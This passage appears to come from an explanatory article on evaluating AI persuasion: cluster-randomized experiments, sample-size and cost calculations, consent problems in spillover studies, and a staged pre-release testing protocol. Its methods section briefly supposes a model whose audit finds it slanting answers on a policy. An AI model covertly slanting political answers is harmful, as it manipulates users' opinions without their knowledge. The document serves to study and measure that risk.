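The method relies on influence staying within each group. That is plausible for remote villages but much less so for people who spend hours a day on social media. If the AI's arguments spread to the groups with no coverage, opinions there will shift too, and the measured effect will be too small.

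### Randomizing clusters of a network

Online friendships don't divide neatly into villages. Johan Ugander and colleagues proposed a method for such networks in *Graph Cluster Randomization* (2013), which proceeds as follows:

1. Map who has ties with whom.
2. Use an algorithm to divide the network into clusters, with as many ties as possible inside them and as few as possible between them.
3. Toss a coin for each cluster. Either everyone in it gets the AI or nobody does.
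4. Find the people who got the AI along with all their neighbours, and the people who went without it along with all theirs. A less strict version accepts a large share of neighbours instead of all.
5. Compare the opinions of the two sets, giving more weight to people who were unlikely to end up in either.

Assigning the AI to whole clusters of people gives researchers enough cases to study in which a person and all their friends get it. If researchers tossed a coin for each person, someone with ten friends would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of getting the AI along with all ten. If those eleven people fell into two clusters and researchers tossed a coin for each cluster, the chance would be 1 in 4.

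The weights are the inverse of those chances. Someone with a 1 in 4 chance counts four times, and someone whose friends are spread over four clusters, with a 1 in 16 chance, counts 16 times. Without weights, people whose friends are all in one cluster would dominate the result, and they may respond differently from people whose friends are spread over many.

This method estimates the difference between a world where everyone uses the AI and one where nobody does, as long as people are affected only by their own use and that of their immediate neighbours. For Ana, that difference is the full 10 points. Because everyone in the comparison got the same treatment as their friends, the method can't separate the effect of Ana's own conversation from the effect of her friends' conversations. Two-stage randomization can, and it also estimates the effect of partial coverage, which is closer to how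 people use chatbots.

A social media platform could run such an experiment because it knows which of its users are connected. A company that offers only a chatbot usually doesn't know this, so it would have to use towns or workplaces as rough clusters. Many connections would then cross cluster boundaries, which generally pulls the estimate down towards the direct effect.

### What a large experiment costs

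The number of people needed in each group follows from a standard formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.7 ÷ d².

Detecting the 0.034 standard deviations that Velez and colleagues found for covert persuasion takes 15.7 ÷ 0.034², or about 13,600 people per group.

Measuring opinions beforehand lets researchers run the experiment with far fewer participants. If people's answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, the earlier answers account for 0.8² = 64% of the variation in the later ones, and researchers need only 36% as many people, about 4,900 per group.

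Assigning whole clusters has the opposite effect, because people in the same cluster resemble each other and each extra person adds less information. The intra-cluster correlation measures this resemblance as the share of all variation in opinions that lies between clusters. With clusters of 100 people and a correlation of 0.02, the required number is multiplied by

1 + (100 − 1) × 0.02 = 2.98.

Without baseline adjustment, each group then needs about 40,500 people in 405 clusters, so the whole experiment needs about 81,000. Velez and colleagues paid up to $32 per person over the eight weeks. At that rate, participant payments alone would total about $2.6 million.

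Researchers with a fixed budget should usually add clusters and survey only some of the people in each, because making clusters larger does little to reduce the number needed. With 1,000 people per cluster and the same correlation, the experiment would still need about 285 clusters per group, and seven times as many people.

A cluster experiment does have one advantage in sample size, because the effect it measures includes spillover. If spillover raised the effect from 0.034 to 0.05 standard deviations, the required sample would fall from 40,500 to about 18,700 people per group.

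Measuring spillover by itself is harder. In Ana's groups, 50% coverage moves the people who didn't talk to the chatbot by 1.5 points, and detecting this takes about 250 clusters of 100 people at each level of coverage. At 10% coverage they move by 0.3 points, and detecting that takes more than 4,800 clusters. Researchers will therefore learn little about spillover from realistic levels of exposure. They have to measure it at high coverage and extrapolate to lower coverage, which could mislead them if there is a critical size in between.

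### People who never agreed to take part

Participants in an experiment on spillover can consent for themselves but not for their friends. The University of Zurich's Reddit study caused an outcry because forum users hadn't agreed to be in it, and a cluster experiment could affect many more people.

Persuasion researchers usually tell participants the truth straight afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues used invented charities, funds and supplements, then debriefed everyone with a video and a compulsory quiz. They also kept the possible harm well below what European law would call significant, because causing real harm would be indefensible. These safeguards are hard to apply to studies of spillover. Debriefing people immediately may leave them with nothing to pass on, but if researchers wait a month, participants may have repeated a false claim to friends whom the researchers can't reach.

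One way around the problem is to enrol complete groups, such as student houses or sports clubs. Every member agrees to join a study in which some of them may see persuasive material, and nobody learns who did until the end. But warning people this way may make them harder to persuade, and groups in which everyone agrees to join may be unusually trusting or close.

An evaluation can also remove influence instead of adding it. If an audit has already found that a model slants its answers on some policy, the company can correct the slant in a random half of towns and compare them with the rest. Everyone would have been exposed to the slant without the experiment, so it leaves nobody worse off as long as the company corrects the slant everywhere once it has the result. This design works only for influence that is already happening, so it can't test an unreleased model.

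Researchers could study the spread of accurate information about vaccination or tax refunds, which would do little harm. But true and useful facts may spread more easily than partisan opinions, so the result would probably be an upper limit on how far such opinions would spread.

### What a developer can learn before release

Before releasing a model, a developer can measure how persuasive it is, whether it will argue for harmful positions, which way its ordinary answers lean, and how rivals or extra sources change its effect. The developer can't observe who will use the model for politics or what they will tell their friends.

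Data from the previous model can fill some of the gaps. People's habits probably change more slowly than the models do, so last month's logs are a reasonable guide to how many users will raise a subject. Estimates of how long the effect lasts also have to come from an earlier model, because few developers would delay a release by ten months to complete a follow-up survey. If 15% of the old model's effect remained at follow-up, the developer can assume the same percentage for the new model and check later.

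OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release makes sense for influence operations, which depend on what the operators do as well as on the model. But monitoring shows only what people do with a model. To learn what opinions they would have held without it, OpenAI would need to keep a random group of users on the old version and plan that comparison before the release.

Developers also can't monitor how people use a model that anyone can download and run privately, or withdraw it if it proves too persuasive, so only tests done before release can affect the decision to release it.

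### A staged protocol

Few models will justify an experiment on 81,000 people. A developer could instead decide in advance how large a population effect would be unacceptable, start with the cheapest tests, and stop once the results make an effect that large implausible.

| Stage | Test | Approximate size | Result that justifies the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Audit of ordinary answers and of requests to persuade, plus exposure from existing logs | Thousands of simulated conversations | The answers lean one way, or the model agrees to argue for a side |
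| 2 | Conversations with one source and with three, measuring both opinions and actions | 300 to 3,500 people per group | Either version has an effect that, multiplied by likely reach, exceeds the limit |
| 3 | Follow-up surveys, a rival persuader, and questions about later discussions | About 6,300 people per group | The effect still exceeds the limit after fading and competition, or could do so with plausible spillover |
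| 4 | Random rollout to individual users, with a survey of consenting friends | About 13,600 people per group | Users change in ordinary use, and their friends change too |
| 5 | Two-stage or graph cluster randomization | About 40,500 people per group, in clusters of 100 | – |

Stage 2 needs the group with three sources even if a single source has no effect. Otherwise the developer would stop testing the opinions and actions that spread only through several people. Stage 2 should also test several sets of instructions.

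Suppose a developer sets the limit at 0.2 points on a 0–100 scale and tests the chatbot from the earlier city example, which moved 5% of adults by 10 points. The stage 2 estimate is 0.5 points, so testing continues. At stage 3, accounting for fading lowers the estimate to 0.075 points.

Spillover would have to multiply that by about 2.7 to reach the limit, which means each point of change in one person would have to produce about 0.6 points among other people. If participants report discussing the subject with one person on average, that person would have to move 60% as far as they did. The pairs test could rule this out, but most developers would reasonably stop without running it.

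If the vote were next week instead, the effect would have little time to fade, so the estimate would stay near 0.5 points. The developer would then have a reason to restrict political persuasion without waiting for stage 4.

If friends don't change at stage 4, the random rollout already gives a good estimate of the population effect, and the developer can skip stage 5. Stage 5 is still needed for behaviours that people may adopt only when many others do, such as joining a boycott, because a rollout to scattered users would show no spillover even if a concentrated campaign could start a cascade. It should then include groups with coverage above the suspected critical size, and every member should have agreed to take part.

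A developer who stops early should redo the calculation whenever reach changes. In the example, 0.075 points at 5% reach becomes 0.3 points at 20%, and a model can gain that many users without becoming more persuasive.
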